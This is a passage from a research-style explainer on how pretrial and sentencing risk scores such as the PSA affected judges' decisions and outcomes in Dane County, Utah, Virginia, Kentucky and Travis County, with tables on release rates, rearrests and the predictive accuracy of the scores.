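| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

For every 100 of these defendants, the printout led the commissioner to demand cash from 13 more, nearly always $500 or less. Defendants with low scores became more likely to get a signature bond.

This is consistent with Imai and colleagues' finding of little overall impact, because they compared only the total number of signature bonds, in which the stricter and more lenient decisions cancel out. The 2020 interim report had found the same pattern when it separated defendants by score, and the full trial confirmed it with more cases.

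The changes in decisions did not affect outcomes. In the final data, 28 percent of cases with the PSA involved a new arrest or citation before the case ended, compared with 27 percent of cases without it. Danser and colleagues also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. They concluded that the PSA "simply had no effect," causing neither the hoped-for improvements nor any harm.

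That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The published summary gives no confidence intervals, but they can be estimated. If the court stayed as busy as it was in the first year, the trial covered about 5,600 hearings. A simple 95 percent interval for the effect on the new-arrest rate would then run from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 3. The PSA almost certainly did not prevent a large share of new arrests in Dane County, but it could have prevented a few, or caused some.

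The county decided what to do before it had these results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told court officials in a December memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The final findings arrived four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* repeats the conclusion that the PSA "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements" and still describes it as a tool that commissioners may use.

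### Utah: harsher judges and no hearing

Utah's judges knew much less about each defendant than Dane County's commissioner did. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there in which judges first decided about release without a hearing. A judge logged into an online system and read the charges and a sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. She could also search for the defendant's criminal record. About half the time, she also had the PSA. No lawyer spoke for either side, and the defendant could not speak.

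The trial took place in Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. It randomized people rather than hearings, so defendants stayed in the same group if they were arrested again. It excluded people with records from other states that Utah's software could not read. The judge could release the defendant without cash bail, set low or high cash bail, or, in a small number of cases, order the person held without bail. Imai and colleagues analyzed 9,855 cases, using only each person's first arrest during the study.

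They report each combination of recommendation and decision as a share of all the cases in a group. When judges did not see the PSA, it recommended release in 66.0 percent of cases. Judges released the defendant in 13.3 percent and demanded cash in the other 52.7 percent, so they granted release in 20 percent of the cases where the PSA recommended it (13.3 out of 66.0). When judges saw the PSA, the two shares were 18.0 and 46.1 percent, so they granted release in 28 percent of such cases. The other figures in this table come from the same arithmetic, and "released" again means released without cash bail.

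| Utah trial | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 42% | 48% |
| Released when the PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| Released when the PSA did not recommend release | 15% | 16% |
| Released overall | 18% | 24% |
| New arrest within two years | 16% | 17% |

Agreement rose by 6 points in Utah, almost the same as in Dane County, but release rates without the PSA were very different. Utah judges who didn't see it were less likely to release people it recommended releasing than Dane County's commissioner was to release people for whom it recommended cash. The PSA made Utah judges more lenient when it recommended release, but did not make them stricter when it didn't.

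Because of this, the PSA reduced the number of errors in Utah, at least if both kinds count equally. Cases in which judges released the defendant and a new arrest followed rose from 2.2 to 3.0 percent of all cases, while those in which they released the defendant and no new arrest followed rose from 16.1 to 20.6 percent. The subtraction that gets around the selective labels problem gives a 4.5-point drop in false positives and a drop of about 3.6 points in total errors. The drop in total errors is unlikely to be due to chance, since a simple 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 5 points. These estimates are unadjusted and based on rounded percentages, and they assume that the PSA affected new arrests only by changing who got cash bail.

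The judges could have made fewer errors without getting better at telling which defendants would be arrested again. They were demanding cash or ordering detention in 82 percent of cases, while only about 16 percent of defendants had a new arrest, so almost any push toward release would have reduced the total number of errors. About 16 percent of the additional people they released had new arrests, roughly the average for all defendants. That estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that the score led judges to release especially safe defendants. The PSA spared about five people a needless demand for cash for each additional defendant who had a new arrest after release. Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how people weigh the two errors.

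Overall, 16.3 percent of defendants were arrested again when judges did not have the PSA, and 17.1 percent when they did. The simple interval for this difference runs from a 0.6-point reduction to a 2.3-point increase with the PSA. The trial can rule out a reduction of more than about 1 point because it had over five times as many first arrests as the interim Dane County data.

The most likely benefit in Utah would be less time in jail, since judges released more people without asking for money. But a release order does not guarantee that someone leaves jail, and another judge may later change a cash bail order. The Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* lists days in jail before trial, missed court dates and new arrests among the outcomes that the trial would measure. The trial was then planned for five counties. The Access to Justice Lab also began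 a trial in Iowa, where district associate judges in Polk and Linn counties would receive the PSA in only some cases. Searches turned up no final report from either state. Dane County is the only one of these sites with published findings on the full set of outcomes, so nobody can tell yet whether its results are typical.

### One commissioner, and what he could learn

Additional cases make the Dane County results more precise but not much more general. Because Hanson heard nearly all the cases, the trial mostly measured how one man responded to the PSA. He liked the tool and said it used most of the factors he already considered important. A commissioner who disliked it might have ignored it. One with less experience, or with different ideas about which facts matter, might have changed far more decisions, for better or worse. Researchers would need a trial with many judges to learn how much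 responses differ among them.

Hanson could also have applied what he learned from the printouts to cases that had none. He told the researchers that as he became more familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing part of what it would have shown. Also, because the county randomized hearings, a defendant whose printout he had seen in March might come back in June without one, and he might remember the record.

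Either kind of carry-over would make the trial understate the PSA's influence and hide any benefit that had spread to both groups. If the judge became better at choosing whom to release in every case, new arrests could fall across the whole court without any difference between the groups.

Learning probably did not erase the PSA's entire effect. Hanson said that he could rarely be sure of his guesses, because the staff who filled in the PSA had more records and more time to search them. The commissioner also kept making different decisions with and without the printout, so he cannot have absorbed everything in it. But the trial cannot show how much he did absorb. Randomizing people, as Utah did, does not solve this problem, because a judge there still saw some defendants with scores and others without.

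One remedy is to randomly assign some judges to see the score in every case and others to see it in none, but a court with one main commissioner can't do that. Another is to compare whole courts before and after they introduce a score. This captures whatever judges learn from the score, but without random assignment, other changes over the same period could also affect the results.

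## What happened when whole court systems introduced scores?

Virginia, Kentucky and Travis County, Texas, each began using risk scores for a large class of defendants on a set date. Researchers compared decisions before and after that date. In all three places some decisions changed, but far fewer than the rules accompanying the scores called for, and the changes faded. Crime did not clearly fall in any of the three.

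### Virginia: a score for felony sentencing

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes, which threatened to overwhelm its prisons. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the legislature's remedy was to divert the lowest-risk 25 percent of drug and property offenders who were otherwise headed for jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk score to identify them, tried an early version in six judicial circuits, and introduced a revised one statewide in July 2002.

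The score covered people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. It used age, criminal history, gender, employment and marital status to estimate the chance of a new felony conviction within three years. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet after conviction. If the total fell below a cutoff, the judge saw a checked box on the cover page labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." Someone with a prison recommendation under the guidelines could then get probation or a shorter stay in jail, and someone with a jail recommendation could get probation. The judge could ignore the box. People above the cutoff got no recommendation from the score, so it could be used only to recommend leniency.

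*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but neither public safety nor incarceration detectably improved. An earlier working paper (Stevenson and Doleac 2019) compared defendants just above the cutoff with those just below it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. Sentences also changed far from the cutoff, rising by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and falling by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. But judges diverted only 44 percent of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores.

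Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with defendants whose crimes or records made them ineligible, over the two years before and the two years after July 2002. A change in sentencing that affected everyone should also appear in the ineligible group. The estimates below come from their *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article, and the simple 95 percent intervals are calculated from its standard errors.

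| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sentenced to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony charge within three years of sentencing | +0.6 points | −1.0 to +2.2 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |

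A rule that could only recommend leniency did not reduce incarceration, probably because judges treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. They diverted more people with a recommendation from incarceration and fewer people without one, and the two changes cancelled out.

Only the result in the last row of the table is hard to explain by chance, and it suggests more crime. It's weak evidence of harm, because Stevenson and Doleac tried many measures of reoffending and one may stand out by luck. The 2019 version reports more mixed results, with a small but statistically significant rise in new convictions within three years of sentencing and some evidence of fewer new charges after five or seven years. Neither result is statistically significant in the published appendix, which uses a slightly different sample.

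These intervals are much narrower than those from the first year in Dane County, but the score could still have prevented a few crimes. It might, for example, have led judges to lock up 20 more high scorers per 1,000 defendants and divert 20 more low scorers. According to the working paper, released defendants in the top tenth of scores had a reoffending rate about 14 percentage points higher than those in the bottom tenth. Even if all 40 people came from those two groups, the change would prevent only about three new convictions per 1,000 defendants, a reduction of 0.3 points that the data can barely rule out.

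The comparison has other weaknesses. Only about 70 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible had a score on file, partly because officials were less likely to prepare one when a plea agreement already fixed the sentence. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors made some of the decisions that Stevenson and Doleac attribute to judges. Virginia also made juvenile records easier for prosecutors and probation officers to obtain when it introduced the score. That change applied to ineligible defendants too, so it should not bias the comparison much.

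Judges differed widely in how they used the score. In an earlier brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal advocacy group, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent of the people recommended for diversion, while the most lenient diverted almost 70 percent. Some of this variation reflects which programs a county can offer. *Risk and Resources*, a study based on 24 interviews in Virginia, identifies the availability of alternative programs as one influence on how people use the score. But diversion was uncommon in many of the state's most populous counties, so a shortage of programs probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

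The working paper found no evidence that the score changed the statewide gap between Black and white defendants' sentences, though it could not rule out a moderate increase. In courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black ones.

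### Why young defendants got leniency despite high scores

Age weighed heavily in Virginia's score. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added only 9. Among defendants with the same recommended sentence under the guidelines, those aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely than younger ones to fall below the cutoff.

Judges were often more lenient with young defendants despite their scores. In the working paper, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence. That is a large difference, since they diverted only 16 percent of all defendants above the cutoff. In the published appendix, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

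Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges were lenient with young people because they could tell which ones were safer than their scores implied. They built their own forecast of reoffending from more detailed records, and when they also held that forecast constant, the leniency barely changed. Judges might still have known something that was in neither set of records, but Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that judges were pursuing a different aim. Courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy because they are impulsive and easily influenced by friends, and many stop committing crimes as they grow up. A judge can agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old.

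A score can prevent less crime if judges won't lock up young people for being young, because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. Judges did become somewhat harsher toward young defendants after the score was introduced. Defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent.

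Leniency toward the young probably doesn't fully explain the missing benefit. Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison makes high scorers more likely to commit crimes later, which could cancel out the crimes it prevents while they are inside. They found the opposite near the cutoff. People who scored just above it were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 percentage points less likely within seven. This might not hold for people with much higher scores, and the pattern for new convictions was too uncertain to interpret.

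They also checked whether the score was a poor predictor. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the person who reoffended had the higher score about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Their own machine-learning model, which used more information, reached only 59 percent, so a better formula would not have helped much.

### What strict adherence would have done

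Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. They concluded that fewer people would have been incarcerated but young people would have received longer sentences. The size of both effects depends on what "following the score" means, because the rule didn't specify the exact sentence for diverted defendants or what should happen to anyone above the cutoff. The published appendix includes results for four definitions.

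| Sentence below the cutoff | Sentence above the cutoff | Incarceration | Sentence length | Incarceration of under-23s, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | Whatever the judge chose | −19 points | −40% | +12 points |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison | Whatever the judge chose | −7 points | −12% | +8 points |
| No jail, or 12 months in jail if the guidelines said prison | Average for people with the same score and guidelines | +5 points | −20% | +11 points |
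| No jail or prison | Average for people with the same score and guidelines | −7 points | −51% | +16 points |

The percentages for sentence length are rough because the calculation counts no sentence as a two-week sentence. The third version increases incarceration, probably because it averages sentences. If half of a group of high scorers got 12 months in jail and the other half got probation, averaging would give all of them six months in jail. A court that imposed uniform sentences could choose a better rule than averaging.

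All four versions are worse for young defendants than the judges' actual decisions. The working paper's main simulation also raises incarceration of people under 23 by 15 points relative to older defendants. Its results for race are less stable. One version raises incarceration of Black defendants by 3.7 points relative to white defendants, but the increase is smaller and no longer statistically significant when low scorers with a prison recommendation get short jail sentences instead of going free.

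The effect on crime is harder to simulate. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac declined to estimate it because doing so would have been too speculative. The published article includes an estimate, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize as slightly higher reoffending. They explain that the simulation assumes that people who were locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Nobody can check this assumption because of the selective labels problem. If judges had locked up the riskier low scorers, diverting all low scorers would cause more crime than the simulation predicts.

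The simulations also assume that nobody else would change their behavior. Prosecutors fill in some of the worksheets and negotiate most of the pleas. If a low score guaranteed diversion, a prosecutor who wanted a defendant in prison could insist on a charge that made him ineligible, or resolve doubtful items against him. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that officials manipulated scores near the cutoff, but officials had less reason to do so while judges could ignore the scores.

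Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders in 2001, which the working paper covers and the published article leaves out. Its rule worked in the opposite direction. High scores raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and low scores changed nothing. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent overall. In a separate paper, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. Several judges told them that a low score protects a judge if a defendant who was sentenced leniently commits another crime. That could explain the drop for rape, because judges who had already wanted to be more lenient with some defendants could now cite a low score.

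### Kentucky: release as the default

Kentucky's courts had used pretrial risk scores since the 1970s, but not consistently. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a score when deciding on bail. It also made immediate release without a cash deposit the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges could still depart from it.

If judges had always complied with the reform, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63 percent to 100 percent. In their 2018 brief, Stevenson and Doleac report that it rose to 67 percent, about a ninth of the possible increase. Within a couple of years, the rate had fallen below its pre-reform level. The median judge released only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Some judges released more than 70 percent of them this way, and others released almost none.

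Judges' bail decisions can change more than the release rate does, because some defendants would have paid the bail anyway. Albright's natural experiment, also from Kentucky, found much larger effects on bail decisions in marginal cases.

According to Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Stevenson concluded in separate work that the reform increased both missed court dates and pretrial crime. Kentucky therefore didn't get what supporters of risk scores often promise, which is more release without reducing public safety. The increases don't show that judges got worse at choosing whom to release, since releasing more people usually brings more of both.

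The Kentucky evidence is weaker than Virginia's. It mainly compares cases before and after one date, without a similar group of defendants whom the reform didn't affect. Many judges already had access to scores before 2011, so the comparison measures the effect of making scores compulsory and adding a default, which could differ from the effect of giving judges scores for the first time.

### Travis County: an overnight change

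On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, went from scoring almost no defendants to scoring more than three-quarters of them. The county did not announce the date beforehand. It used the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which scores defendants on age, past missed court dates, previous jail terms, employment, housing stability and drug use. A pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up the points and assigned a low, moderate or high risk category. The officer often also recommended release or detention, and passed recommendations for release to a judge.

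The published study by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compares people booked into jail just before the change with people booked just after it. The two groups should be nearly identical, because nobody could have timed an arrest to get a score or avoid one. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 percent, and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. Neither effect lasted beyond two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial didn't increase, though there was some evidence that nonviolent crime did.

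The 6.5 and 8.5 percent figures are relative changes. In the 2018 working paper, Sloan and colleagues estimate that release without a financial bond rose by 3 to 5 percentage points and that detention, defined as more than two days in jail, fell by about 3 points. Both effects seemed larger for poor defendants, as one would expect because people with money could already buy their release, but that difference could be due to chance.

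The county did benefit during those two months, because fewer people spent days in jail before trial. But nonviolent rearrests may have risen. The working paper's estimates are all increases of about 1 percentage point, though only half are statistically significant even by a weak standard. If the estimates for detention and rearrest were both right, there would be one additional nonviolent arrest for every three people who avoided detention. The estimates for violent rearrest are all slightly below zero, and the most precise one rules out an increase of more than about 0.04 percentage points.

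The sudden start makes this the cleanest of the three comparisons, but it is also the narrowest because it covers only the period around one date in one county. Judges and pretrial staff were trained at about the same time, so the result combines the effects of the scores, the officers' recommendations and the training. The county's records also lacked the type of bond for about one defendant in ten. Sloan and colleagues found no jump in these gaps at the changeover, so they probably don't explain the result.

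### Why the effects faded

The simplest explanation, which Sloan and colleagues suggest, is that judges in Travis County paid attention to the scores while the training was fresh and the policy was new, then went back to their old habits. This fits how quickly the effect disappeared. In Dane County, by contrast, staff reminded the commissioner if he forgot to mention the PSA.

Virginia's judges may have chosen more deliberately to stop relying on the score. The difference in sentences between people just above and just below the cutoff was largest in the score's first two years. It soon shrank, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of recommended defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may have tried the score and not found it useful.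 They cite a survey in which only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered it, and a judge who told an interviewer, "I also don't go to psychics." The score was right 58 percent of the time, so it may have been reasonable for judges to stop relying on it.

But the difference at the cutoff could have shrunk even if judges were still using the score. A judge who understood the score well would treat people just either side of the cutoff almost the same. Over time, judges might have paid less attention to the checked box and more to the facts behind it. The fall in diversion is better evidence of declining use, though the commission raised the cutoff slightly in 2004. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's judges, 46 percent of eligible offenders counted as low risk in 2016, above the original target of 25 percent. A larger group probably includes more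 people whom judges are reluctant to divert.

A visible failure could also destroy judges' trust in the scores. If a defendant with a low score goes home and kills someone, the judge who released him may face public anger, while nobody notices the people she jailed unnecessarily. Every eight years, circuit judges in Kentucky face an election and those in Virginia need reappointment by the legislature. They therefore have a reason to rely less on the scores after a bad case, but none of the three studies identifies a case that caused the decline. A single notorious crime should cause a sudden drop across a state, but Virginia's decline in diversion was gradual. Many local failures in different years could also produce a gradual decline.

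Changes in cases and staff are harder to rule out, especially in Kentucky. If judges there had only forgotten about the scores, the release rate should have returned to its old level. It fell below that level, so something else probably lowered it, such as more serious charges or new judges with stricter views. The reform may still have been keeping the release rate higher than it would otherwise have been. Such changes are less likely to distort Virginia's comparison at the cutoff, because people on both sides of it went to court in the same years, under the same judges.

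### Why combined results look better

Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools in a 2019 meta-analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that places using the tools had less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85), and that both results were statistically significant.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.63 means the odds of incarceration with a tool were 63 percent of the odds without one. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, the odds are 1 to 1, and multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of 0.63 to 1, or a jail rate of about 39 percent. If 30 percent would otherwise reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 lowers that to about 27 percent.

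Virginia's results were much less favorable. If 80 percent of eligible defendants would have gone to jail or prison without the score, the pooled odds ratio implies a fall of about 8 percentage points, but the Virginia data rule out a fall of more than about 1 point. If 15 percent would have had a new conviction, the pooled result implies a fall of about 2 points, but the Virginia data rule out a fall of more than about 0.3 points.

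Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Newer reviews haven't had much better evidence to work with. In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Lawson's team found little evidence that the tools affected groups differently, but also found few high-quality studies. In their own 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Their review isn't systematic, so the choice of studies could have influenced that conclusion.

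Weak studies can make risk scores look better than they are by attributing the effects of a wider reform to them. New Jersey introduced a score as part of a bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. But the state had also changed many of its bail rules. Stevenson and Doleac point out that governors appointed New Jersey's judges, and that two governors in a row had championed reform.

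## How much can a score help if it predicts weakly or bail changes little?

A judge can reason well about a risk score and still get no benefit from it if the score adds little to what she already knows, or if her decision has little effect on what the defendant does next. Danser and colleagues' "current best guess" is that both were true in Dane County. They think the PSA separated high-risk defendants from low-risk ones poorly, and that bail deterred few people from missing court or committing crimes.

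### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure how well a score predicts rearrest by its area under the curve, or AUC, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia. The AUC is the chance that a random person who was arrested again has a higher score than a random person who wasn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Virginia's sentencing score had an AUC of 0.58.

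Pretrial tools predict somewhat better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six of them, including the PSA and COMPAS. More advanced formulas might not raise these AUCs much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, possibly because a short list of facts about age and criminal history contains few complex patterns.

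A tool's performance also varies from place to place, so researchers test it against local outcomes in what they call a local validation. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, list 12 earlier validations of the PSA. They call an AUC below 0.55 poor, 0.55 to 0.63 fair, 0.64 to 0.70 good, and anything higher excellent. The PSA's scores for missed court dates and for new arrests were each good or excellent in seven of the 12 validations and fair in the other five. These labels are generous, since a tool with a "good" AUC of 0.64 still ranks 36 of every 100 pairs wrongly.

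Pennington County's results were worse. The table covers 4,570 cases in which the defendant went free on a promise to return.

| PSA score | Missed a court date | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 36% | 39% |
| 5 | 43% | 49% |
| 6 | 41% | 50% |

Each column uses the PSA's score for that outcome. The percentages imply an AUC of about 0.63 for new arrests but only about 0.55 for missed court dates. If a judge in this county had demanded cash from everyone who scored 5 or 6 for missed court dates, she would have restricted 38 out of every 100 people. Of those 38, 16 would have missed court and 22 would not. Of the 62 people she released, 21 would also have missed court.

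The average also combines groups for which the score performed very differently. Among white defendants, the share who missed court rose from 16 percent at the lowest score to 47 percent at the highest. Among Native American defendants, who made up 63 percent of the cases, it fell from 57 to 40 percent. Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county stop using this score to set release conditions.

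The county's records may make the score look worse than it is. Staff could record a missed court date or a new arrest for each case, but not both, so someone arrested first never counted as missing court. People with high scores for missing court are probably arrested more often too. The study also left out everyone who had to post bail, because the researchers couldn't tell who had paid and gone free.

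Danser and colleagues found a similarly flat pattern in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their cases ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly with the score. The same was roughly true of new arrests and violent arrests. But high scorers may have spent more days in jail, leaving them less time to miss court or be arrested, and some had closer supervision. If jail and supervision prevented some missed dates and arrests, the PSA was better at predicting what people would do without those restrictions than these figures suggest.

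### When the number means something different locally

The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people. A score is well calibrated if the chances it implies match how often the event happens, so that about 10 percent of people given a 10 percent chance of arrest are arrested. If everyone's chance of arrest fell by half, the ranking would stay the same, but a judge who relied on the old rates would think everyone was twice as likely to be arrested as they were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

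The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* describes a gap of this kind in Cook County, Illinois. In the data behind the PSA, 55 percent of people with the highest score for new arrests were arrested again before trial. In Cook County, only 24 percent of released people with that score faced new charges in the 15 months from October 2017. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because not every arrest leads to a charge. Also, more than half of the county's "high risk" defendants stayed in jail, and those released may have been the safer ones. Still, a judge who believes the chance is 55 percent when it is closer to 24 percent could easily demand cash from someone she would otherwise release.

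Arrests for violent crime are so rare among released people that even a large relative difference in risk may not help a judge much. An advocate told The Appeal that 1 percent of released people with a violence flag were arrested for a new violent offense, compared with half of 1 percent of those without one. By those figures, flagged people were twice as likely to be arrested for violence, but 99 out of 100 were not.

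### A score built from facts the judge already has

A score with a respectable AUC can still be useless to a judge who already knows the facts behind it. In a hypothetical court with 200 defendants, 100 have missed a court date before, and 40 of them will miss another. Of the 100 who have never missed one, 20 will. A score that is high for the first group and low for the second has an AUC of 0.62. But it adds no information for a judge who reads the record and gives past missed dates the right weight. To help a judge, a score has to separate defendants who look alike to her or correct the weight she gives to what she sees.

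In Dane County, much of the information in the PSA was already available in the courtroom. Wisconsin law requires the commissioner to consider a defendant's convictions, whether he is on bail in another case, and whether he has broken release conditions before. The commissioner heard the prosecutor's summary, and Greiner and colleagues observed that the commissioner sometimes also looked up parts of the record on a desktop computer. The staff who filled in the PSA searched the same state database. The district attorney was frustrated that his office's search duplicated theirs and was sometimes less complete. Other judges who could review bail later in the case had access to the PSA printouts, but few consulted them.

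The PSA cannot have been entirely redundant, because it changed some of the commissioner's decisions. But the printout also listed the events behind the scores, so the more thorough search for those events may have influenced him, rather than the scores themselves. A court could test this by giving the judge the full list of events in every case and adding the scores in only half.

Utah's judges had no prosecutor's summary, so they should have learned more from the PSA than Dane County's judges did. The PSA did predict new arrests in Utah. Among people whose judges did not see it, about 13 percent of those it recommended releasing had a new arrest, compared with 22 percent of the others. But the PSA raised agreement only about as much in Utah as in Dane County.

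### How many people bail affects

A perfect forecast has no effect on defendants' behavior unless the judge can act on it. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5 percent of Dane County's defendants would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond but not with cash bail, while the rest would behave the same under either.

They attribute the estimate to recent developments in statistics without naming the method. It is probably close to one that Imai and colleagues developed for the same trial in 2020. That method compares people with similar recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, who received different decisions:

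Share that cash bail would stop = misconduct rate with signature bonds − misconduct rate with cash bail

Suppose that, among 30-year-olds with one pending charge, 32 percent of those given signature bonds are arrested again, compared with 26 percent of those given cash bail. The method's estimate would then be that cash bail prevents a new arrest for 6 percent of this group, while 26 percent would be arrested under either decision and 68 percent under neither. Averaging these estimates over every kind of defendant gives a figure for the whole county. The raw rates from the first year of the trial are in the same range. New arrests followed 29 percent of signature bonds and 23 percent of cash bail decisions, and the gap for missed court dates was also 6 points. There was no gap for violent arrests.

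One of the two assumptions this calculation needs is that cash bail never causes misconduct. Imai and colleagues point out that this could fail if the financial strain of raising the money leads someone to commit a crime. If cash bail prevents misconduct by 8 percent of people and causes it in another 3 percent, the subtraction still gives 5 percent.

The other assumption is that the recorded facts include everything that affected both the commissioner's decision and the defendant's behavior. If the commissioner demanded cash from people who were riskier in ways the data don't record, their misconduct rate would be high despite bail. The subtraction would then make bail look less effective than it is, and the true share would be above 5 percent.

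The trial's random assignment does not establish the 5 percent figure without this second assumption. Imai and colleagues also give formulas for the range possible without it. Applied to their first-year counts for new arrests, those formulas allow any share from about 1 to 41 percent.

Danser and colleagues' label "deterrable" is also a little misleading. The 5 percent includes both people who pay and behave well to get their money back and people who can't pay and may stay out of trouble because they are in jail until their case ends.

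### What a small effect of bail implies

Suppose a score moves 13 percent of all defendants from signature bonds to cash bail, as large a shift as the one among Dane County defendants who scored 5 for new arrests. If, as estimated, 5 percent of the people who move would respond to bail, the misconduct rate falls by 0.13 × 0.05 = 0.0065, or 0.65 percentage points.

Almost no trial could detect a fall of 0.65 percentage points from a starting rate of 27 percent. With 5,600 hearings, roughly the size of the full Dane County trial, researchers would have less than a 10 percent chance of finding it. An 80 percent chance would require about 73,000 people in each group, which is more than 60 years of the county's hearings.

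Better prediction could raise the benefit, but only up to a limit. Dane County's commissioner demanded cash bail from about 25 of every 100 defendants. If the 5 in 100 whose misconduct bail would prevent are spread evenly among defendants, he was already stopping 1.25 of them, which left 3.75. A perfect tool that identified exactly those remaining people could therefore reduce misconduct by at most 3.75 percentage points.

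Given the same numbers, a court could instead use a score to demand cash bail less often. If only one in 20 people responds to bail, the commissioner demands cash from 20 people to change what one of them does, and a court could demand it much less often with little effect on public safety. This fits with Imai and colleagues' conclusion from the first-year data that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe, unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful.

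But a small effect of bail could explain only why missed court dates and arrests stayed the same in Dane County, not why time in jail did, because cash bail keeps some people in jail whether or not it deters anyone. Time in jail more likely stayed the same because the commissioner's stricter and more lenient decisions roughly cancelled out, and because many defendants may have been able to pay the small additional bails quickly.

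### Why equal risk doesn't mean equal response

A risk score estimates what a person would do if released without cash bail. It doesn't estimate how much cash bail would change that. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues argue that judges need both. To the three types of defendant in the 2020 paper they add a fourth, "backlash," for people whom cash bail pushes into crime, and they rename the "risky" type "hopeless":

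| Type | If released without cash bail | If the judge demands cash |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Cash bail helps only with the preventable type. A risk score adds the preventable and hopeless types together because both would be arrested after release.

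Two hypothetical defendants have the same risk. The first would borrow bail money from his mother and try hard not to lose her money, while the second would have to use his rent money.

| | First defendant | Second defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being safe | 68% | 65% |
| Chance of being preventable | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of being backlash | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of being hopeless | 10% | 28% |
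| Chance of arrest if released | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of arrest with cash bail | 12% | 33% |

A perfectly calibrated risk score would be the same for both men, but demanding cash cuts the first man's chance of arrest by 18 percentage points and raises the second man's by 3.

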